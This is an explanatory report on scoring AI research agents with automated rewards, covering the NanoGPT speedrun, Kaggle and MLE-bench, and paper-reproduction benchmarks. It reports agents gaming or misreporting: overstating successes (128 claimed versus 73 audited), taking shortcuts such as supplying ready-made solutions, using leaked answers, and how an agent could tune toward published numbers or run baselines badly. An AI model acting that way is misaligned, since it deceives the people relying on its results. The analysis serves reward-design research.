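| 4. Continued again, with the latest human records | 2,930 | 2,950 |

By the last phase, people had lowered the record to 2,990, and the agents had fallen behind. The agents then beat that record by building on the new human methods, including Contra-Muon, a public contributor's variant of Muon. Claude found Contra-Muon only because the staff had restarted the agent, and neither agent reliably checked for new submissions while working.

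The agents weren't fully autonomous either. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it was stuck on. Claude repeatedly said it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions, which lost about 22 hours in the first phase alone. Codex never stopped, but it sometimes adjusted the same few settings for hours.

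The second phase gives the best evidence about whether the agents can invent methods, because every idea had to pass a novelty check. None beat the baseline. This may be partly because the agents didn't always tune their new optimizers, and a new optimizer usually needs tuning before it can compete with one that people have tuned for months. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents gave up too early on SOAP, an existing optimizer, in the first phase. Both final recipes use SOAP for some layers.

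Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes a more controlled study of 153 runs across 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, so the agents couldn't copy the latest human work. The agents started from a well-tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps, and were told only that a better method existed. The best human result was 2,600 steps, a claim the competition had not yet accepted. A record had to hold on average across eight fixed seeds.

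The table gives some of the results, including how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps each model closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Share of gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
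| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Fable 5's final lead is much larger than that, although Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5. Both models still beat the others when Prime Intellect compared all the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written.

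GPT-5.5 cut training to 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 in August. The two results aren't directly comparable, because in May it had far more time and some human help. But it also had the human records in May, and the size of the gap suggests that much of that result depended on them.

The software around the model seems to matter less. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Prime Intellect's system for giving a model tools and memory. The researchers compared it with other systems on three models and found that the choice of system had little effect on the final records relative to the noise. Kimi K3 did use Prime Intellect's system to set 19 successive records in one 85.5-hour run.

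Almost every model found the same successful ideas, such as limiting the size of weight updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the weights near the end of training. These ideas were all similar to published ones, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The better models ran their experiments more carefully and re-tested their own methods.

They could also reason about the mathematics. Muon treats the update to each layer as a matrix and evens out its strength in different directions by repeatedly replacing each strength x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 and then 0.999. Kimi K3 was working with faster but rougher coefficients, which left strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. It wrote a small program to find better ones and narrowed the range to between 0.98 and 1.00, but when it trained a model with them, the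 loss was slightly worse, at 3.289 instead of 3.287.

Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new methods is due to the models or the speedrun. The reward is plausibly part of the explanation, since saving ten steps earns the same whether it comes from adjusting a setting or from a new idea, and adjusting a setting is more likely to work. People competing on the main track did invent new techniques once the known ones ran out, but they could also change the model's architecture, which the optimizer track forbids.

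### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

The speedrun matters to AI companies only if its methods also work on models much larger than the 124-million-parameter one it uses. Muon is the best evidence that some do. It first appeared in the speedrun's third record, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

However, Muon is only one invention among 77 records, and the speedrun's scores didn't distinguish it from the rest. All the invented ideas together, including Muon, made training 1.6 times faster, far less than the imported ideas did. An agent trained on those scores would have got more reward for finding good libraries than for inventing methods.

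People close to the speedrun doubt that most of its tricks transfer. Bakouch says that contestants often report that methods fail at large scale. The maintainer who reviewed the agents' work for METR called it "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the competition to hobbyists finding better ways to grow E. coli, which would hardly help a well-funded laboratory. The comparison undersells Muon, but it is fair for a change that affects only the last 40 steps of one training schedule.

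METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains in AI came from methods whose benefits grow with scale. A score at one model size can't measure that growth. Suppose one method saves 5% of the training time at 124 million parameters and 1% at 350 million, while another saves 2% at the smaller size and 4% at the larger. The speedrun would reward the first method more, although the second looks far more promising for a large model.

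Testing at a second size would help, and the speedrun already has a track for a 350-million-parameter model, with a target loss of 2.92. A scorer could let agents work on the small model and check their best methods on the larger one. Karpathy similarly tried his agent's changes on a somewhat larger model. Bakouch proposes going further, with a language model and human researchers choosing which methods are worth testing at larger scale. That would make the reward slower, more expensive and no longer fully automatic.

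## What Kaggle competitions show about work done for a score

People were competing for machine learning scores long before anyone trained agents on them. Kaggle, a website founded in 2010, hosts contests in which an organization supplies data and a prediction problem, and the entries with the best scores win, often earning prize money. The score doesn't depend on why an entry works, so the contests show what skilled people produce when only the result counts.

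### Why there are two leaderboards

Kaggle contestants get training data with the correct answers and test data without them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes the scoring. Contestants submit predictions for all the test data, which Kaggle has divided into two parts without telling them which examples are in which. The score on the public part appears on a leaderboard during the contest. The score on the private part stays hidden until the end and decides the winners. In a photo-quality contest that *The Ladder* (2015) analyses, the public part had 3,600 examples and the private part 8,400.

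The private part is necessary because every public score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a contest asks yes-or-no questions, has 3,600 public examples and allows five submissions a day. A contestant could submit 500 sets of random guesses over 100 days, flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote of all 500 sets. The vote would score about 62% on the public part but 50% on the private part.

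Real contestants do milder versions of this. In 2014 Kaggle ran a contest to detect Higgs bosons in particle-physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth.

### What winning entries look like

Many winning entries are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models so that some of their errors cancel out. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but contestants can keep adding models. The winner of the Higgs contest averaged 70 neural networks.

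Contestants also put a lot of work into feature engineering, which means turning raw data into more informative inputs. In a contest to predict New York taxi fares, for example, the data includes the coordinates of each pickup and drop-off, and an obvious step is to calculate the distance between them.

People who work for a score hack it too, and some Kaggle winners did so by exploiting leaks, which are clues to the answers that the organizers left in the data or elsewhere. In a 2011 contest to predict missing links in an anonymous social network, the winners worked out that the network was Flickr, matched its users to public profiles and looked up many of the answers. In 2020 Kaggle disqualified the winners of a contest to predict how quickly pets would find homes, because the team had collected answers from the pet website and hidden them in its code.

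The Netflix Prize, announced in 2006, offered $1 million for predicting film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. Netflix judged entries on a hidden test set, as Kaggle does. The team that won in 2009 blended hundreds of models. A rival blend matched its score to four decimal places but lost because it was submitted 20 minutes later. Netflix never used the full winning blend, and its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the work of running it. But it did adopt two methods from a 107-model entry that had won an earlier progress prize. One was matrix factorization, which describes each viewer and film with a short list of numbers and became a standard technique for recommendations.

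The most useful product of the Higgs contest was XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees and became one of the main tools in later Kaggle contests. It was not the winning entry, so the final ranking did not identify the method that other people would reuse.

### Accurate scores and unreliable rankings

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found very little overfitting, even though thousands of submissions were tested on the same public examples. In one contest with 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracies still agreed closely. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the gap was about one percentage point at most. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had much larger gaps. One of these had not divided its test data randomly, and the other four had test sets that were very small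 or came from very few people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

This is reassuring, but the contestants knew the private score would decide the result, so they had a reason not to chase the public one. An agent rewarded directly for the public score would have no such reason.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, looked at eight Kaggle contests on medical scans and reached a gloomier conclusion, that only two had winners clearly better than an entry at the edge of the top 10%. They compared the winner's margin over such an entry with the evaluation noise, meaning how much the difference between public and private scores varied among entries. The noise was larger than the margin in five contests. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, entries scored worse on the private test data than on the public data by more than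 the winner's margin, which suggests overfitting.

The two findings are compatible because a score can be broadly accurate but too imprecise to separate the best entries. If an entry is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 3,600 examples will typically be off by about half a point. That hardly matters when comparing it with an entry that is right 80% of the time. But if the top 100 entries are all within 0.3 points of each other, their order is mostly luck. Roelofs and colleagues also note that noise can reshuffle the ranks in a crowded contest even if nobody has overfitted. Medical contests are especially vulnerable because their datasets are often small. An agent rewarded for coming first in one would often be rewarded for luck.

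### Agents in Kaggle contests

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned 75 past Kaggle contests into a test for agents. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so in those cases they made new test sets from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agent gets 24 hours and one GPU, and the scorer compares its entry with the contest's original private leaderboard. Unlike a human contestant, the agent never sees a public score. It can check that its file is valid, but it has to hold out some of the training data to measure how good its predictions are.

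The main result is the share of attempts that win a medal. The thresholds follow Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

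In a contest with 2,000 teams, an agent needs to be in the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold.

Like other pass-or-fail rewards, a medal can depend on a tiny difference in score. If 150 of the 1,000 teams in a contest had a perfect score of 1, an entry that scored 0.99996 would win no medal. Some researchers prefer the percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human entries that the agent beats. It gives an agent credit for rising from the 5th percentile to the 55th on a hard contest, an improvement that usually wouldn't change its medal count.

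In 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts at each contest, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests. By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of contests within 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. Each of the 2026 figures comes from a single run through the 75 contests.

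These figures leave out systems that used feedback from the test set. The leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* code repository lists a system from February 2026 that won medals in 77.8% of attempts, but marks it as having used leaked answers. Some of the leaks are obvious. In a contest to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed, one column gives the username of the person who sent the pizza.

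A medal also doesn't mean that an agent is as good as the people who won medals in the original contest. Agents can use methods invented since then, and their models may have been trained on the winners' published solutions. Agents have done far worse on some specialized problems. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia et al., 2026) tested agents running on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on medical-imaging contests, and most of the agents' entries ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. Newer models would probably do better.

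Developers can also train models on contests like these. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on artificial contests.

### How agents pick the wrong entry

An agent working on a contest writes many programs, scores each on validation data and submits the one with the highest score. This often isn't its best program. If one program is right 81% of the time, 20 others are right 80% of the time, and the agent tests each on a different random set of 1,000 examples, the best program will get the top score only about 17% of the time, because one of the other 20 usually scores higher by chance.

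In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much noisy validation scores lower agents' medal rates on the 22 easiest MLE-bench contests. They let agents search as usual, using validation scores, but picked the final entry by its test score, which a real contestant couldn't do. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. Using test scores throughout the search raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points. Changing only the final choice gave the whole benefit for two of the four search methods and more than 60% of it for the other two. Most of the harm from noisy validation scores therefore came from choosing the wrong final entry rather than from misdirecting the search.

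These figures somewhat overstate the loss. Picking the entry with the best test score partly selects for luck on the test, so even an agent that knew the true quality of every program would win fewer medals than one that picked by test score.

Submitting more than one entry is an easy remedy. When Toledo and colleagues took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted the best of their test results, the medal rate rose by about 10 percentage points. Kaggle usually lets human contestants choose two final entries, probably for the same reason.

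A better remedy is to make the validation scores more reliable. In the earlier experiments agents wrote their own validation code and could divide the data differently for each program, so a lucky division or a bug could make a bad program look like the best one. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, fixed the division in advance, hid the answers and ran the scoring where the agent couldn't change it. They tested this on 30 contests:

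| Validation method | Average percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also set aside a third set of data that the search never used. Choosing the final entry by its score on that data made little further difference, so the agents had not overfitted much to the fixed validation data, even after three days of testing programs on it. Roelofs and colleagues found similarly little overfitting among people. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

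### Predictions without explanations

Kaggle's record suggests that an agent trained on hidden test scores would learn to make accurate predictions and validate them carefully, because both raise its score. It gives much less reason to expect that the agent would produce explanations other people can use. People can learn little from a blend of hundreds of models about why viewers like certain films. Other people could reuse matrix factorization and XGBoost, but the inventors got no extra points for making them reusable.

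Understanding a problem can still help an agent score well. The system built by Chen and colleagues keeps a written list of what seems to limit its performance, tests possible remedies one at a time, and leaves fine-tuning and ensembles until the end. On the 22 easiest contests, it reached medal level within its first five working solutions 66.7% of the time. A version that used the same models but simply edited its code in response to past results did so 30.3% of the time.

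But Chen and colleagues built these habits into the system, which didn't learn them from winning medals. The system also counts a hypothesis as supported if a change raises the score by a set amount, which can happen by luck. MLE-bench doesn't grade the research notes that the system writes for people to reuse, so a wrong explanation would win the same medal if it led to the same predictions.

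## Rewarding the reproduction of published numbers

Anyone can read the results in a published paper, unlike Kaggle's test answers, which are hidden. Developers can therefore give an agent a paper, have it run the experiment, and score it by comparing its result with the published one. Papers are plentiful, and reproducing one takes many research skills, from installing old software to deciding whether to trust a result.

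People use the word "reproduction" for three different tasks:

- Rerunning the authors' code. The agent gets the code and data and has to make them work. A scorer can check whether the output matches what other people got from the same code, but a match doesn't show that the result is true.
- Rebuilding the method from the paper. The agent writes the code itself. A scorer can compare its result with the published one, but a mismatch could come from the agent's bug, a detail missing from the paper, chance, or a mistake in the original.
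- Testing the claim under new conditions, such as different data. There is usually no published number to match, so the scorer needs a judge or the result of someone else's test.

*ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests claims from the social and behavioural sciences under new conditions. In each of its 39 tasks, the agent has to find new data itself. The tasks have 3,128 checkpoints in total, which allow partial credit. In machine learning, most work has instead gone into rerunning and rebuilding.

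### Rerunning the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The papers come from CodeOcean, a website that stores research code and everything needed to run it. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the middle level, it gets a file that sets up the software automatically. At the hardest level, it gets the code, the data and a short description, and has to work out the rest.

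The agent then answers questions such as what accuracy a neural network reached after ten rounds of training. It passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and at least one question per paper is too open-ended to guess. Siegel and colleagues set the accepted answers by running each paper's code three times and calculating the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. If the three runs gave 80.1%, 80.3% and 80.5%, the accepted range under the usual formula would be 79.3% to 81.3%.

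In 2024 the best agent passed 21% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. Scores were still low in mid-2025, when the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 26.7% for GPT-5 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own software for running models. That December, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent but 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the benchmark's developers corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth, whose data had gone offline.

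The grading errors matter for anyone who wants to use such a scorer as a reward. When all three of the developers' runs gave the same answer, the accepted range was a single value, so the scorer rejected correct answers that differed only by rounding. It also rejected some answers that Opus 4.5 had reached by a valid but unexpected method. The developers didn't notice these errors while agents were passing only a fifth of the tasks.

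Other errors made the tasks too easy. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in 20 tasks, such as a supplied file that already contained a correct answer. An agent rewarded on those tasks could learn to look for the number instead of running the experiment. After they fixed the errors and shortcuts and added new tasks, the best agent still scored 100% on the resulting 39 tasks, and the next four scored 97.4%. Tasks this easy are no longer much use for training strong models with GRPO, because a group in which every attempt succeeds provides no training signal.

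Nadgir and colleagues also compared people working with and without an agent. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without an agent. The attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long, even though five of them stopped unfinished at the three-hour limit. The agent needed no human help in 19 of its 25 attempts. The comparison measures speed rather than accuracy, because nobody had independently verified the right answers.

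### Rebuilding the method from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, without looking at the original code. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must submit code with a script that runs all the experiments. The scorer runs the script on a fresh machine, so an agent can't just hand in a file of numbers. Starace and colleagues also searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as a paper's original code repository, and gave a score of 0 to the 10 runs out of 646 that had used one.

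They then graded each submission with a rubric, a list of requirements they had written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements of three types: the code correctly implements something, the script successfully runs something, or the output matches a result in the paper. Each requirement is pass or fail and has a weight. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1 to writing the code, 1 to running it and 2 to matching the result. An agent that writes and runs the code correctly but gets a different result would score 50%.

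PaperBench's score is only partly an outcome reward, because it gives credit for steps as well as results, and a language model decides whether the submission meets each requirement. Starace and colleagues checked this judge against human grading and got an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random grading gets 0.49. F1 penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed requirements. The judge is accurate enough to compare models, but an agent in training could learn to exploit its remaining errors.

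In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the main test, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 26.0% in a version that kept it working for 36 hours. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour. These models are now about two years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

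A newer benchmark comes closer to a pure outcome reward by asking for a single number per paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference. For each, they picked the cheapest experiment that would support the main claim and set a tolerance around its result. One task, for example, is to reach 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. How well agents do depends on what the authors released:

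| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of the cost, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing power was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

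The agents can see the number they are supposed to reach, so a language model audits how they got it. It traces each number to the run that produced it and gives a score of 0 if the agent copied the number from the paper or wrote it into the code. The audit is necessary because the agents' own reports are unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but the auditor found 73. One model claimed 43 and had 10, while the strongest model claimed 19 and had 27.

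Comparing a single number gives no credit for a nearly successful attempt. *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, written by someone who worked on a similar test using astrophysics papers, accepts grading exact values but says that people training a model might want rubrics, which provide more signal.

### An agent trained on reproduction

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train an agent called Faraday. They took 100 well-known papers and removed one results figure at a time, which made 242 training tasks and 68 held-out ones. The agent gets the rest of the paper and has one hour on a seventh of a GPU to recreate the missing figure, usually with a smaller experiment. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and can hand the coding to a much larger model.

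A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, which helps it focus the rubric on the paper's claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. A second model inspects the agent's code and compares the agent's figure with the original. It gives marks for the figure's appearance, support for the claim, faithfulness to the method, use of computing time, and honesty. The reward for GRPO training is the average of three such gradings.

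Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks. In the runs where its lead was largest, it had usually carried out the real experiment while the other models took a shortcut. One paper, for instance, tested whether an agent could learn skills in the game Minecraft and use them on new tasks. In Faraday's version the agent had to learn the skills, while Claude gave its agent a ready-made set that already included the solutions.

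The main doubt is whether the judge rewards good science. Its rankings agreed with those of human experts at only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But the experts agreed with each other at only 0.30, and Falck and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed. Separately, experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both other models in 29 of 41 cases, though the judge had already rated Faraday well ahead in these cases.

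### How often results fail to reproduce

All these scorers treat the published result as correct, but often it may not be. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Success generally meant confirming at least 75% of a paper's claims. Raff was more likely to succeed with papers that were easy to read and whose authors answered emails, which suggests that many failures came from missing details rather than false results.

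Machine learning papers often fail to reproduce fully even when their code and data are available. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. Of the 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 reproduced completely. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study of eight language-processing papers with open code and data, of which only 25% reproduced.

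In the largest recent attempt, Hugging Face and alphaXiv ran a 19-day challenge in the summer of 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from ICML 2026. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) gives the results for 2,226 papers. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one false or contested claim in 23%, and only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of the apparent errors were probably the agents' own.

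A result can also be reproducible but wrong because of data leakage, which happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, the training data may contain copies of the test examples. Leakage usually makes the model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found 20 papers documenting errors in 17 fields that use machine learning. Leakage occurred in every field, and the errors affected 329 papers, which they consider a lower bound. An agent that reruns leaky code will get the published number and earn the reward, while one that rebuilds the method without the leak will probably get a lower number and fail.

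### What a wrong original does to the reward

None of these studies shows what share of published numbers are wrong, so the following example uses invented figures. Suppose that 20% are wrong, and that an agent earns 1 for matching the published number and 0 otherwise. An honest agent matches 90% of the correct numbers and 5% of the wrong ones:

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

Another agent knows the published number and keeps adjusting its experiment until its result matches. It succeeds on 90% of both kinds of paper and earns a reward of 0.90. Training would favour this agent, although it learns nothing about which papers are right.

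GRPO could also teach an honest agent to match wrong published numbers. In a group of 20 honest attempts to reproduce a wrong number, about one would match, by luck or by repeating the original mistake. That attempt would get an advantage of +4.36, and the 19 that correctly got a different number would each get −0.23.

The table shows how some possible remedies would change the two agents' rewards, under assumptions explained below.

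| Scoring rule | Honest agent | Tuning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Match the visible number | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hide the number | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Use only results that a second group has confirmed | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Also pay for documented discrepancies | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Plant false numbers in a fifth of the tasks | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Hiding the number removes the target, so at best the tuning agent does no better than the honest one. The reward is still wrong on 20% of papers, where it favours attempts that repeat the original mistake. Hiding the number is also difficult, because a model may have memorised a famous paper or may find it online. Even without the number, the text usually reveals the finding. In one of Falck and colleagues' tasks, the paper had trained a network to produce a regular rhythm. With the figure missing, GPT-5.5 still adjusted the network towards that behaviour and picked a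 point in training when the result looked right. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers 12 research areas, hides the tolerances and the reference evidence but leaves the published values visible, so an agent could still aim for the exact value.

Using only results confirmed by a second group works better if that group is independent. If confirmation reduces the share of wrong numbers from 20% to 2%, the honest agent earns 0.88 and has little to gain from tuning. But a second group that reruns the same leaky code will confirm the same wrong number. Confirmation also takes work and favours papers that are easy to reproduce. An agent trained only on correct papers also gets no practice at noticing wrong ones.

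Another option is to score the direction and size of an effect instead of the exact number. Suppose a paper reports 79.4% for its method and 76.0% for the baseline, while the agent gets 77.9% and 74.8%. Both the agent's numbers are lower, perhaps because it used different hardware, but the improvement of 3.1 points is close to the published 3.4. Raff used similarly flexible criteria, for example accepting a 300-fold speedup when a paper claimed 700-fold.

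Scoring only the direction of a published effect prevents a scorer from failing good work over small numerical differences, but it doesn't help when the effect itself is false. It may even make it easier to tune toward the published result, since an agent can produce an improvement by running the baseline badly. Direction alone is also a poor reward because most papers report that their method helps, so an agent could usually guess the answer.

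Rewarding closeness to the original number has similar problems. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) measures the gap between the original and reproduced performance as a share of the larger one. If the original is 80, a reproduction that gets 76 has a gap of 5%, and one that gets 84 has a gap of 4.8%. Training an agent to minimize this gap would penalize it for doing better than the original, and would reward it for getting closer to the original number even when that number is wrong.

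Planting errors is the only remedy in the table that gives the honest agent a higher reward than the tuning agent. The scorer starts with results that there is good reason to trust, changes the published number in a fifth of the papers, and rewards the agent for finding the true value. If the honest agent finds it 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.90. The tuning agent reproduces the false number whenever there is one, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. The scorer could also plant a leak in the code and measure how much the score falls without the leak.

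Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A changed number might contradict a figure elsewhere in the paper, and the agent could learn to look for contradictions instead of running the experiment. Using papers with known problems would avoid this. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the REPRO-Bench benchmark deliberately includes both social science papers that reproduce well and ones that reproduce badly, and the agent has to rate each from 1 to 4. But such tasks take a lot of work to make, because someone has to investigate every paper first.

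The remaining remedy is to reward an agent for showing that a published number is wrong. The table assumes that a documented discrepancy earns as much as a match, and that the scorer accepts 60% of genuine discrepancies and no false ones. The honest agent then earns 0.84, which is still less than the tuning agent earns. The two would earn the same if the scorer accepted about 89% of genuine discrepancies. Doubling the reward for a discrepancy would lower this threshold to about 45%, but it would also give an agent that can't get a method to work more reason to claim falsely that the paper is wrong.

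The ICML challenge seems to have awarded the same number of points for verifying a claim as for falsifying one. In a discussion with ProCreations, the participant who came second, another user posted the winner's record: 1,770 verified claims, 160 falsified ones, 3 small-scale tests and 8 inconclusive results, for 3,863 points. That total fits two points for each verified or falsified claim and one for each small-scale test. Under that scoring, the winner had no reason to prefer confirming a paper to refuting it.

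Such a reward depends on how carefully someone checks the refutations. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification. Doing the same for the thousands of attempts in a training run would be slow and expensive. Failing to reproduce a result is also weak evidence by itself that the result is false. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) observes that it may take several teams to convince researchers that a published result is false. Checking is easier if the agent has found the cause of the failure. If it reports a leak, for example, the scorer can run the code with and without the leak to see whether the published number depends on it.

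## Beating a baseline that may be weak

In a reproduction task, an agent tries to reproduce a published result. To reward an agent for a better result, a scorer can use the gain over baseline, which is the new score minus the baseline score.

A reward based on the margin over a baseline rises as much when the baseline gets worse as when the new method improves. Suppose an old method scores 76% with good settings, but the supplied code has a poor learning rate and scores 70%. An agent that only fixes the learning rate earns 6 points. Another agent invents a method that could score 78%, but doesn't tune it properly, so it scores 75% and the agent earns 5 points.

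The harm from a weak baseline depends on who runs it. If the scorer measures the baseline once and uses that number for every rollout, GRPO on a single task trains the agent the same way whether the number is 70 or 76. The weak baseline then mostly misleads people about what the agent has achieved, and makes any pass-or-fail threshold too easy. If the agent runs the baseline itself, as researchers do for most papers, it can raise its reward by running it badly. For example, an agent that improves the method from 76% to 78% and tunes the baseline properly gets a reward of 2, while an agent that improves nothing but compares the old method at 76% with a badly tuned copy at 70% gets 6.

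### A gain of 21.4 points or 0.6

The search by Si and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Task | Search result | Supplied code | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 69.4% | 48.0% | 68.8% |
| Text prediction (training time) | 19.7 minutes | 35.9 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the mathematics task, the search scored 21.4 points higher than the supplied code but only 0.6 points higher than the best student entry from a Stanford graduate course, which had assigned the same problem with the same training time. The best student therefore achieved about 97% of the search's gain. The remaining 0.6 points could be luck, especially since the score is the highest accuracy reached at any point in the run.

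The winning method was simpler than the baseline. The supplied code used standard GRPO, which corrects for how much the model has changed since it wrote its answers and caps the size of each update. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that training worked better here without the correction or the cap, and then carefully tuned the other settings. A language model that sorted the ideas classed the winner as tuning, meaning it only changed settings the supplied code already offered. Sonnet's best idea that needed new code reached 67.4%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got their best results from new code, but reached only 60.0% and 61.6%.

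This result is still useful to anyone who wants to train that model on those problems, but it is weak evidence that the agent can invent algorithms. Agents also seem to be best at tuning. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation that cost about $100,000, describes current research agents as closer to "engineering optimizers" than to fully autonomous researchers.

On the text-prediction task, the search covered 48% of the distance to the human record when measured in minutes, but only 21% on a logarithmic scale. The comparison was uneven because people had been lowering the record for over a year and a half, and because the search aimed for the lowest loss after 25 minutes rather than the shortest time to reach the target.

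Sonnet's best recipe for this task lowered one setting from 0.117 to 0.021 when training was 59.65% complete. Such precisely tuned values seem unlikely to help on another model.

### How common weak baselines are

Human researchers also benefit from weak baselines, which make new methods look better. Several groups have rerun published comparisons to see how often this happens.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested three designs for language models. The LSTM dated from 1997, while RHN and NAS were from 2016 and had better reported results. NAS came from an automatic search using reinforcement learning. They tuned all three designs with the same automatic program and gave them equal numbers of parameters. The table shows perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model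 predicts text, so lower is better. All the models have between 24 and 28 million parameters.

| Design | Best earlier result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
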